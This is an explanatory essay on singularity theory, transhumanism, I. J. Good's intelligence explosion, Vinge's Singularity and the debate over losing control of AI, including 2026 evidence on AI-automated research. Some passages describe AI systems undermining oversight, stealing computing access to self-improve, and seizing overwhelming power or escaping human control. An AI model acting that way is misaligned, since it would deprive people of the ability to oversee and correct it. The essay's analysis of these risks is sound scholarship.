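# The technological singularity, transhumanism and the debate over losing control of AI

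## What the terms mean and where the ideas began

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which technology, driven by greater-than-human intelligence, changes the world beyond what earlier people could foresee or steer. Transhumanism is the view that people may and should use technology to overcome the biological limits of their bodies and minds. Many of the same people have held both ideas, and both raise the question of whether the end of human rule, if machines surpass us, would be a disaster, humanity's rise to a higher form of life, or an inheritance that passes to our successors. Writers had sketched versions of these answers by the late 1950s. Researchers who today study how people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI) are concerned with the same event and mostly expect it to be a disaster. People disagree about how much of the older thinking these researchers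 have adopted.

### Transhumanism, posthumans and superintelligence

The biologist Julian Huxley (1957), the first director-general of UNESCO, proposed the name in his essay *Transhumanism*. He wrote that the human species can, if it wishes, transcend itself as a whole, rather than through an exceptional individual here and there. He summed up the belief as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", a formula that does not involve machines.

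In another, bolder passage of the essay, reproduced on the web page *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, Huxley expected a kind of existence as different from ours as ours is from that of Peking man, an extinct human relative whose fossils were found near Beijing. This is hard to reconcile with man remaining man, since we don't think of modern humans as Peking men who have realised new possibilities. The same page traces the modern sense of the word to Max More and his colleagues at the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation of the 1990s.

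A posthuman is a being, descended from humans or made by them, whose capacities far exceed those of any present human. The term covers both a person with a rebuilt body and brain and a machine that was never human, so "humanity will become posthuman" and "posthumans will replace humanity" can describe the same future. "Critical posthumanism" is a separate movement in the humanities that questions whether the human being should be the centre and measure of thought.

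A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual task. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called such a mind an "ultraintelligent machine" and argued that it could design even better ones. Superintelligence is a higher bar than artificial general intelligence, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes as a hypothetical system that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park initiated the report, and more than 30 countries and international organisations have nominated experts to its advisory panel.

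Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers or users intend, or what is good for people. Bengio and colleagues treat it as a system's propensity to act as people intend, or as their values and norms require. Those people may be the developers, the users, a particular community or the whole of society, so a system can be aligned with the company that built it but misaligned with nearly everyone else.

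### Three meanings of "singularity"

People use the word "singularity" for several claims at once. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007), a writer on the future of AI, separated three of them in an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. For each, he set out a modest core claim and a stronger one.

He associated the thesis of accelerating change with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The thesis holds that technological change feeds on itself, so it is faster today than 500 years ago and was faster then than 5,000 years ago, while people intuitively expect the future to bring about as much change as they have already lived through. In the strong version, change follows a smooth, typically exponential curve, which a forecaster can use to predict when a technology such as AI will arrive.

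The event horizon thesis comes from the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge. It holds that humans have been the cleverest beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years, and that all progress has come from human brains. In this view, once technology improves on the brain, the future will differ in kind from the past. The strong version adds that nobody can predict anything beyond that point. Yudkowsky illustrated this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To know where it would move, a person would have to play at its level.

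Yudkowsky credited the idea of an intelligence explosion to Good and also defended it. The idea is that intelligence makes technology, and if technology can make greater intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. Yudkowsky imagined people with brain-computer interfaces who use their improved minds to design the next generation of interfaces. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process runs at the speed of transistors instead of neurons until it reaches physical limits.

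Whether the loop explodes depends on each improvement leading, on average, to more than one other. If each leads to 0.9 of another, the series 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on adds up to ten. If each leads to 1.1, the fiftieth round alone is over a hundred times as large as the first. Someone can therefore accept the core claim, that the loop exists, and still deny that it explodes.

Each thesis can be true while the others are false, because each depends on a different fact. Accelerating change is a claim about the whole history of technology, and the acceleration could continue for a long time without any mind becoming smarter than a human's. A single laboratory could set off an intelligence explosion even after a century of stagnation, provided the ratio stayed above one. A machine somewhat smarter than its makers could baffle them without being able to improve itself much, and in that case there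 would be an event horizon but no explosion.

The core claims support one another, as Yudkowsky observed, but the strong ones conflict. For example, a forecaster might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the strong event horizon claim, because the forecaster is predicting what superhuman minds will do. It also contradicts the strong intelligence explosion claim, because progress should by then be far ahead of the old curve.

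Absolute unpredictability looks like the least secure of the strong claims. A chess player who could not guess Deep Blue's next move could still predict, with some confidence, that it would beat him. People may likewise be able to know something about a superintelligence's aims without knowing its methods. Anyone who tries to align such a system in advance assumes that they can.

None of the three theses establishes who will rule afterwards. In Yudkowsky's own example of the self-improvement loop, people with implants improve their own minds. Anyone who concludes from any of these theses that human rule will end must also assume something about what the new minds will want and whether people will be among them.

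### Early answers to who ends up in charge

Long before the computer, Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, suggested that machines would come to surpass humans. His letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, reprinted in *A First Year in Canterbury Settlement With Other Early Essays*, appeared in the newspaper *The Press* on 13 June 1863, less than four years after Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. Butler treated machines as species with a line of descent. He wrote that the watch might one day entirely replace the clock and remain as the only surviving type of an extinct race. He thought people were themselves creating "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth" by giving machines, every day, more of the self-regulating, self-acting power that would be to machines what intellect had been to humans. He expected that, in the course of ages, people would find themselves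 the inferior race. In his account, this happens gradually through useful improvements, without people deciding to give up power or machines seizing it.

In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, the physicist J. D. Bernal (1929) imagined altered humans in charge instead of machines. He foresaw the colonisation of space and the mechanisation of the human body, and gave this scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. He doubted that everyone would take part, because evolution seldom transforms a whole way of life into another. More fish, for example, have stayed in the sea than have left it. He thought a class of scientists, technicians and like-minded people, perhaps a tenth of the world's population, might turn into something new and leave the others behind.

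Bernal's scientists begin as advisers and come to power so quietly that hardly anyone notices. As psychology grows more rational, advice gains power relative to force, until the advisory bodies hold real sovereignty. The majority, prosperous and busy with the arts and religion, is content to let more efficient people run the machinery that satisfies its desires. Its rulers learn to maintain "a perfect docility under the appearance of perfect freedom". If people eventually realise that something terrifying has happened, it is too late to do anything about it.

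Bernal took two objections to this seriously. Scientists cannot easily become a separate caste, because they depend on outsiders for the routine labour of large experiments and must recruit new talent from as wide a population as possible. They are also emotionally conservative, and would be more shocked than anyone at the suggestion that they were founding a new species and abandoning mankind. Bernal thought both obstacles would weaken with time, as scientific corporations gained their own funds and the public lost the ability to judge what the experiments were about.

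In Bernal's account, what then happens to the rest of humanity depends on whether there is enough room for both types. If there is not, the better organised beings will reduce the numbers of the others until these no longer seriously inconvenience them. If the new humans have moved into space, old mankind may keep the Earth, perhaps as a "human zoo" so well managed that its inhabitants do not know they are in one. Huxley, writing 28 years later, held that the whole species could rise together, but Bernal had already given reasons why it might not.

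Alan Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, addressed listeners of *The '51 Society*, a discussion programme that the BBC Home Service produced in Manchester. He argued in a few sentences that thinking machines would outstrip human powers, would not die, and could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other, so people should expect them to take control at some stage, in the way mentioned in Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872). *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), a paper on how to respond to such an event, points out in a footnote that the machines in *Erewhon* never do take control. Butler's letter of 1863 had described a slow change of rank between humans and machines, whereas Turing's wording suggests a stage at which control changes hands. Turing's argument has a large gap, because he gave the machines no motive and did not explain how their superior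 intelligence would give them power.

The mathematician John von Neumann's views come to us through his friend Stanislaw Ulam. In *John von Neumann* (1958), published the year after von Neumann died, Ulam recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" beyond which human affairs as people knew them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function stops being well behaved. An essential singularity is the worst kind, because near it the function neither settles on a value nor grows steadily towards infinity. Ulam did not say whether he meant the term in this technical sense, or which of the two men had chosen the word. But it was in print by 1958, so Yudkowsky was wrong to credit Vinge with coining it.

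In Yudkowsky's scheme, the remark fits mainly with accelerating change and slightly with the event horizon. It doesn't mention intelligent machines or anyone taking over. Just before it, Ulam quoted von Neumann's worry that "entirely different things may occupy the human mind in the future", which assumes that human minds will still be active. Citing the passage as an early forecast of machine rule means reading later ideas into it. Ulam also gave a mixed verdict on his friend as a forecaster. Most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War had been amazingly correct, but a calamity he had thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

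### Loss of control

Governments and researchers now call what Turing expected "loss of control". Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which at least one general-purpose AI system has come to "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. They trace the concern to Turing, Good and Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and report that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is. California's Senate Bill 53 and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI include duties for developers to assess and reduce such threats.

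The glossary of the same report uses a different wording, "no clear path to regaining control". The two are not equivalent, because whether a path is clear depends on what people know, and a path that nobody can see may turn out to be easy.

Bengio and colleagues focus on active loss of control, in which AI systems undermine oversight. They distinguish this from passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI so broadly for decisions and other important functions that human control erodes. Turing's machines fit the active form, while Butler's slow succession and Bernal's contented majority are closer to the passive one, although the rulers of Bernal's majority are altered humans. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that enough disruption alone can make people lose control, without any AI gaining it. The paper also objects that work in this field often leaves "control"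 undefined. Bengio and colleagues define it in their glossary as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it, but they do not specify whose desires count.

The definition of loss of control given by Bengio and colleagues also doesn't settle whether a willing transfer of power counts. Suppose that a country's voters, after long debate, hand their government to an AI system they believe to be aligned, and give up every means of taking it back. This fits the wording of the definition, because the system then operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible. But Bengio and colleagues place loss of control among "risks from malfunctions", and their glossary defines a malfunction as a system's failure to operate as its developer or user intended. The voters' system operates exactly as they intended, so on that reading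 they have given control away rather than lost it. If they had kept a working power to dismiss the system, this would clearly not be loss of control, since somebody would still be in control.

Other passages come close to the question without answering it. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone might direct an AI system to undermine control because they believe less human control is desirable, and that some people may want to lift restrictions on AI for ethical reasons. In those cases a few people act without the consent of the rest. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says loss of control could occur through deliberate human decisions to release highly agentic AI, which acts with great independence, but deciding to release a system is different from deciding to let it govern. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* comes closest to an answer.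 In a footnote on cases where control is impossible to regain, it predicts futures that are probably less than ideal, from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity. This is a forecast about the outcome, and anyone who regards AI as a worthy heir will dispute it.

The word "anyone" leaves another gap in the definition used by Bengio and colleagues. The *Singapore Consensus* uses "human control" instead, which means the same thing for present-day systems. The two phrases differ for posthumans, because a mind copied from a human brain into a computer might well count as someone without being human in the ordinary sense. If such beings directed all future AI systems, ordinary people might have no say in anything. Under Bengio and colleagues' wording, neither this situation nor Bernal's zoo, where the keepers are in control, would count as a loss of control.

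## I. J. Good's intelligence explosion

Turing expected thinking machines to take control, but he said little about how they would get so far ahead of the people who built them. I. J. Good, who had worked with him on German codes at Bletchley Park during the Second World War, proposed a feedback loop in which intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones. People still argue about whether this loop would keep accelerating or gradually stop. The answer affects how much time people would have to notice and correct a problem.

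### The argument of 1965

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

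The documentary maker James Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his book *Our Final Invention*, points out that people who quote this paragraph usually drop the proviso. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) defends the idea of an explosion and *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, by the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2016), doubts it, but both end the quotation just before the proviso. The shortened quotation reads as a promise that machines will do our inventing for us, but Good made this conditional on the machine being willing to explain how to control it. The condition is somewhat circular, because a machine that gives honest instructions for its own control is already behaving as its makers want. It also covers only the first machine, although Good expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later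 ones and declined to guess what principles they would use.

"Unquestionably" is too strong for Good's premises. He compared the machine with any single person, but no single person designs a computer. A machine could be better than every individual engineer and still be worse than thousands of them working together. Good also assumed that a machine able to design better machines would do so, either because somebody gave it the task or because it took up the task by itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out another implicit assumption, that the process can be repeated, so that a first AI creates a second, the second creates a third, and so on.

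The philosopher David Chalmers explained in 2010 why the process would repeat. Suppose people build a machine that is more intelligent than they are, and therefore better at designing machines. It can then design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. Since people designed the first machine, it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to the next machine, and the series continues as long as each machine uses this ability.

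A series can keep rising without rising very far, however. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half as large as the last, and the system's intelligence never more than doubles. Chalmers's argument for an explosion depends on what he called the proportionality thesis, which Yudkowsky quotes from a 2012 reply. This is the claim that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Good's paragraph offers no argument for the thesis.

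### From utopia to extinction

Good had described the explosion six years earlier in a report for IBM, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people would hand all the problems of science and technology over to machines and would no longer need to work. He thought this could lead to a utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the problem. "The important thing," he wrote, "will be to give them the aim of serving human beings." In today's terms, he was calling for alignment, whereas in his 1965 proviso he called for obedience. The two can differ, since an obedient machine will also serve an owner who wants to harm other people.

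Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a route to an intelligence explosion. He thought the main difficulty was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, people could probably then build one with the latent intelligence of a baby, and for a small percentage more, one with that of the baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. By "explosive" he meant only far faster than any previous development in science, a much weaker claim than unlimited growth.

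Good also noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a better one. He proposed letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. This keeps the explosion going, but it leaves people with a growing, selfish machine. He was similarly relaxed about rivalry between states. He wanted there eventually to be a single machine under United Nations control, and he thought that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would presumably decide to join together.

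Good thought it more likely than not that machine intelligence had no ceiling. If it did have one, he wrote, the main hope for explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women. Such breeding would be a biological form of intelligence amplification, which means raising human intelligence instead of building a separate machine mind. At this stage Good shared an interest with the transhumanists, though he treated better humans as a fallback in case machine intelligence proved limited.

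Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that "the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Barrat links this claim to the Cold War and to Good's experience at Bletchley Park, where early computers had helped to defeat Germany. Good expected ultraintelligent machines to cause social problems, but thought they might solve these along with the problems caused by "microbes and men".

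By 1998 Good had changed his mind. That year, aged 82, he received the IEEE Computer Society's Computer Pioneer Award and wrote a short biography of himself in the third person for the occasion. Nobody read it out at the ceremony, but Barrat obtained a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's longtime assistant. In it Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in his opening line should be "extinction". He thought that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and that people were lemmings.

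This is a brief remark in an unpublished document, and "suspects" is a cautious word. But the reason Good gave shows that he had lost confidence that rival countries could hold back from building machines that surpass people, or that the outcome would be good if they didn't. He did not withdraw his argument that machines would surpass people. In 1962 he had left it to the machines to resolve the rivalry between America and Russia.

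### The mathematics of an explosion

A simple equation makes the disagreement precise. Let I stand for a machine's capability, and suppose that the machine does the work of improving itself. Its capability then grows at a rate that depends on how capable it already is:

dI/dt = cI^k

The constant c sets the overall pace, and the exponent k describes how strongly present capability helps further progress. Suppose capability starts at 1 and c is 1 per year. If k is 0.5, capability after t years is (1 + t/2)². If k is 1, it is e^t, which is ordinary exponential growth. If k is 1.5, it is 1/(1 − t/2)², which becomes infinite after two years.

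| Years | k = 0.5 | k = 1 | k = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.25 | 2.72 | 4 |
| 1.5 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 16 |
| 1.9 | 3.80 | 6.69 | 400 |
| 2 | 4 | 7.39 | infinite |
| 10 | 36 | 22,026 | no value |

With k at 1.5, growth becomes infinite in finite time because each doubling takes only about 71% as long as the one before. The first takes about seven months and the second about five, and infinitely many fit into two years. With k at 1, every doubling takes a little over eight months. With k at 0.5, the first takes ten months, the second fourteen, and later ones take longer still.

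The dispute about the explosion is therefore mostly about k, which represents whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. A machine that becomes twice as clever can do more research, but the remaining discoveries may also be more difficult. If the extra ability outweighs the extra difficulty, k is above 1 and growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it. If the extra difficulty is greater, k is below 1 and the machine still improves without limit, but at a falling percentage rate.

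The constant c also matters, because for any k above 1 the equation reaches infinity after 1/(c(k − 1)) years. If k is 1.5, this takes two years when c is 1 per year and twenty years when c is 0.1. No real machine becomes infinitely capable, so the equation must stop applying by then. The equation also sets no upper limit on intelligence. Growth never stops, even when k is negative, so anyone who believes in a hard limit needs a different equation.

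Walsh raises two mathematical quibbles. The first is that many believers in a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite at any particular date and so contains no mathematical singularity. The second is that exponential growth depends on the scale, since the same growth looks linear if one measures the logarithm of intelligence. This counts against treating exponential growth as special, but it has less force against the case where k is 1.5, because a quantity that becomes infinite after two years also does so on a logarithmic scale.

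### Objections to the runaway

Walsh expected machines to surpass people within 30 or 40 years, but thought that people might have to do much of the programming themselves, painfully. One of his objections to an intelligence explosion is that thinking faster is different from thinking better. A dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess. This is a good reply to arguments based only on the speed of computer chips, but a weaker one once a system can do research, because faster or more numerous researchers get more done.

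Another objection is to the assumption that human intelligence is a tipping point. Good's progression from lizard to baby to baby Newton illustrates this assumption, since he thought the last step would cost very little extra. In 1965 he similarly thought it fairly probable that a machine of ordinary human intellect could become ultraintelligent at double the cost. Walsh replied that human intelligence is one point on a wide spectrum and that nothing marks it as the point where rapid growth begins. He allowed that some other level might be a tipping point, and that level could also be below human intelligence.

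Walsh gave most weight to the difference between being good at a task and being able to get better at it. By 2016 neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people had made all the improvements to the method of training them. This is no longer entirely true. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that AI systems have recently beaten the best previous results on some optimisation problems in AI research, though they still often fail at complex debugging.

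Walsh supported this objection by noting that humans find it far easier to learn a task than to learn how to learn. Average scores on intelligence tests rose only slowly over the last century, and he suggested that machines might struggle in the same way. Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from people's difficulty in improving their own intelligence. People have never been able to use advances in agriculture, science or computing to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons. An AI could use its gains to acquire more hardware and develop better algorithms, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than ours.

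Diminishing returns are the most serious difficulty for Good's argument. Walsh cites Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that the deeper scientists go into natural systems, the more specialised knowledge they need for each further step. Cunningham and colleagues raise a similar objection to Good's claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow, arguing that it may not if ideas become harder to find or some necessary input runs short. They cite research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, which found that past progress helps further progress far too weakly to sustain an acceleration. Steady growth in these industries has required ever more researchers. This is strong evidence about research done by people, but it leaves open what happens when better technology also produces more and better researchers.

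Walsh's remaining arguments are that physical laws limit any machine and that some problems are beyond any computer, however fast. Both are true, but they limit how intelligent anything can eventually become, and Walsh saw no reason to think humans are near that limit. A machine that stopped improving far above human intelligence would raise the same question of who is in charge as one that kept improving.

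### One project or the whole economy

Even people who expect rapid growth disagree about where it would happen. The economist Robin Hanson studied an economy in which emulations of scanned human brains can be run on computers as workers. Yudkowsky reports that Hanson concluded in 1998 that such an economy would double in months. In Hanson's model, growth is spread across the whole economy, and nothing is smarter than an existing person.

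Yudkowsky describes a wider view that he associates with Hanson, but notes that Hanson had not confirmed the description. On this view, world output has grown roughly exponentially for decades as many clever people and firms reinvested their gains, and replacing brains with silicon is no reason to expect that pattern to change. One AI is unlikely to matter much next to an economy of seven billion people, so progress in AI will come mainly from that economy. The changes would be unprecedented but slow enough for people to have some chance to react.

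Yudkowsky instead describes a single AI that rewrites its own software, or buys or steals access to far more computers, and uses each gain to make the next. By the time the easy improvements run out, the AI is clever enough to design proteins, order them by email from laboratories and use them to build molecular factories. People would have little warning, and the group that built the AI, or the AI itself, might end up with overwhelming power.

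Yudkowsky illustrates the difference in speed with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 further neutrons, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because about 0.6% of the neutrons came out after a delay. Had the immediate neutrons alone reached 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. This factor is different from the exponent k. A factor just above one is enough for exponential growth, while k must exceed one for growth faster than exponential. The reactor shows why delays matter, though Yudkowsky does not offer it as evidence about AI. An AI that improves its software can use the gain at once, whereas one that needs new chip factories has to wait for them.

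Evidence from the AI industry supports a position between the two. Companies now use their own models to develop the next ones, and they don't need the rest of the economy to improve first. But the research takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of the computing power OpenAI spent on research and development in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. If better ideas need ever larger experiments, a company must buy more chips, and how many it can buy depends on money from investors and customers. A single company could then pull ahead for a while and still depend on the rest of the economy for chips and money.

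### The evidence in 2026

Researchers now usually call Good's idea recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better AI systems, which in turn design better ones. Two of the economics paper's authors work at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. In a 2026 note for METR, they complain that some people use the term for any feedback from AI to its own development, others for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and others only for development without people. Someone who announces that recursive self-improvement has begun may therefore mean something that Good's critics would accept.

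In the weakest sense, an intelligence explosion has clearly begun. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that in August 2026 AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier. OpenAI reported in September that its systems routinely completed research tasks that would take its staff days. Both reports appear in *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, the research institute GovAI's summary of a longer paper. An OpenAI chart that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced shows the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rising from almost nothing in February to about 600 dollars in late August.

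These are the companies' own figures, and they mostly measure how much work AI does. They don't directly measure how much faster AI improves as a result. A laboratory could automate a quarter of its research and still be limited by the remaining three quarters or by a shortage of chips.

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate the strength of the loop. They asked whether k exceeds one, meaning that a rise in the efficiency of AI algorithms produces a more than proportional rise in the rate of further improvement. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration", and reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that becomes infinite in a finite time.

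Cunningham and colleagues calculate the effect of one improvement as it goes around the loop. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common scale for AI models. If algorithms become 1% more efficient, a model gains about 0.065 points on the index. If each full point makes research 15% more productive, that gain raises research effort by about 1%. They assume that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, because both have roughly tripled each year. The threshold is therefore 15% per point, where each improvement leads to another of the same size.

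To find the actual value, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points comes to roughly 9% per point, below the threshold. Productivity would have had to rise about tenfold to reach it. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, but they also think the return per point has been rising.

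The result depends heavily on uncertain inputs. The assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year comes from one study, and Cunningham and colleagues list other estimates ranging from 1.5-fold to tenfold. If efficiency grows tenfold a year and everything else is unchanged, the threshold drops to about 7% and the loop already sustains itself. With an estimate of 2.5-fold for the largest models, the threshold rises to about 18%. The calculation is therefore only a weak reason to doubt that an acceleration is under way.

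On 28 September 2026, a group of 22 researchers published *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026). The group includes Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They consider what would happen if AI took over AI research completely. Only thousands of people work on the most advanced models today. Because AI systems can be copied, automation could add the equivalent of millions more workers, who would also become more capable with each new model.

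董 reports in *AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, that the paper relies on historical estimates of the returns to research effort. The central estimates for three fields of AI research range from about 1.2 to 1.9, and any value above 1 makes the loop accelerate. If such returns continued after full automation, progress could become ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

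This is consistent with the lower estimate by Cunningham and colleagues, who measured a loop in which people still do most of the research. Chan and colleagues start from the point at which people are no longer needed, so their forecast depends on whether AI systems can reach that point and whether the historical returns continue afterwards. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, they warn that hardware limits, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns could slow or prevent an explosion.

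Progress could also speed up for a while and then slow down. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level code that runs on chips. If it already achieves 50% of the possible efficiency, even a perfect AI programmer can only double its efficiency. AI may also improve quickly in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers quickly, but slowly at everything else. Politics is another obstacle, since local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. The METR researchers found none of the technical reasons for a slowdown overwhelming, and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

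Good's explosion starts when somebody builds an ultraintelligent machine. In the version that Chan and colleagues describe, AI systems only have to be good enough at AI research to start the explosion, which then produces superintelligence. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model in which improvements either grow or fade from one development cycle to the next. The switch from fading to growing need not happen at any particular level of capability, and it can happen before progress visibly speeds up. Progress can also be rapid without the switch. A government that relies on the speed of progress to decide when to act could therefore act too late or unnecessarily.

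Chan and colleagues warn that people may have little or no oversight of automated research, and that the superintelligent systems it produces could irreversibly escape human control. They ask governments to place auditors inside AI companies, limit how fast capabilities grow and develop the ability to shut down dangerous experiments. They also want international agreements that would let countries slow down without fear of falling behind. Good had come to think that countries' fear of falling behind made it impossible to prevent machines from taking over.

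## Vernor Vinge's Singularity and the claim that it cannot be stopped

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, made much the same argument in print five years before Good concluded that nobody could prevent machines from taking over. Vinge popularised the name "Singularity" for this event. His claim that it cannot be stopped is still relevant to whether governments should try to slow AI down.

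### From a magazine column to a NASA symposium

Vinge recalled in 2001 that he had first used the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reproduces this recollection and part of a column he wrote for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983. In the column he predicted that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was partly complaining as a novelist that anyone who set a story more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back, or the world of the story would be unintelligible.

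Ten years later, Vinge developed the idea in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center helped to sponsor. He predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Ulam's recollection of von Neumann but thought von Neumann had meant ordinary technical progress. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the Singularity, and wrote that without it there would only be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

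Yudkowsky later associated Vinge with the event horizon thesis, but the 1993 paper combines it with the other two, accelerating change and the intelligence explosion. Vinge used the steady improvement of computer hardware to estimate when the Singularity would occur, and he expected greater intelligences to create still greater ones on ever shorter time scales.

### Four routes and a date

Vinge described four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people. A large computer network and its users might wake up together as a superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the user could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

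Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence. This is sound only if the routes can fail independently. Four independent routes, each with an even chance of success, would give about a 94% chance that at least one succeeds. If all four needed the same condition, and that condition had an even chance of being met, the chance could be no higher than 50%. Vinge wrote that the first three routes depended largely on better hardware. In notes from 2003, printed in a later edition of the paper (Vinge 2013, *Technological Singularity*), he added that the biological route also depended on it, though indirectly. Having four routes therefore offers little protection against a halt in hardware progress.

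Vinge's friend Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent the past thirty years promising results within thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In 2003 he still thought the range reasonable, and just over four years of it remain.

Vinge's dates depended on the brain's computing power, which was very uncertain. He reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. One minority thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of it, while another suspected they might be short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing the smaller gap takes about fifteen years, until 2007, and closing the larger one takes about fifty, until 2042, which is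 well outside Vinge's range.

Vinge thought that if the larger gap was real, the Singularity might never come. Hardware progress would level off because chips would become too complex to design without more automation. People would live in a golden age with very powerful machines, but progress would end.

By 2003 Vinge believed he had missed the best argument against his forecast, which was that people might have enough hardware and still be unable to organise it into a superhuman mind. He proposed a half-joking law that the maximum effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of hardware. Each tenfold improvement in hardware would then add the same amount to that maximum, so even exponential progress in chips would produce only linear progress in what programs can do.

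Vinge recommended watching large software projects and attempts to apply ideas from biology to networks of many processors. The AI systems of the 2020s owe much more to the biological approach. Developers train neural networks on large numbers of chips instead of programming each ability by hand, so they have avoided much of the difficulty he had in mind. This doesn't refute his law, since returns to extra computing power can still diminish, but the difficulty of writing ever larger programs is now a weaker reason to expect AI to stall.

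### Faster minds and better minds

Vinge distinguished two kinds of superhuman mind. Weak superhumanity is a human-like mind that runs much faster. At a million times human speed, it could do about 19,000 years of thinking in a week. Strong superhumanity is a qualitatively better mind, and Vinge admitted it was hard to say what it would be like. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight.

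Vinge used the example of a fast-thinking dog to argue that most people who imagine superintelligence do not imagine anything strange enough, because they picture a human mind that runs faster. He thought the best guesses about life after the Singularity would come from considering "strong" superintelligence, which differs from human minds in more than speed. Walsh later used the same example to argue against an intelligence explosion.

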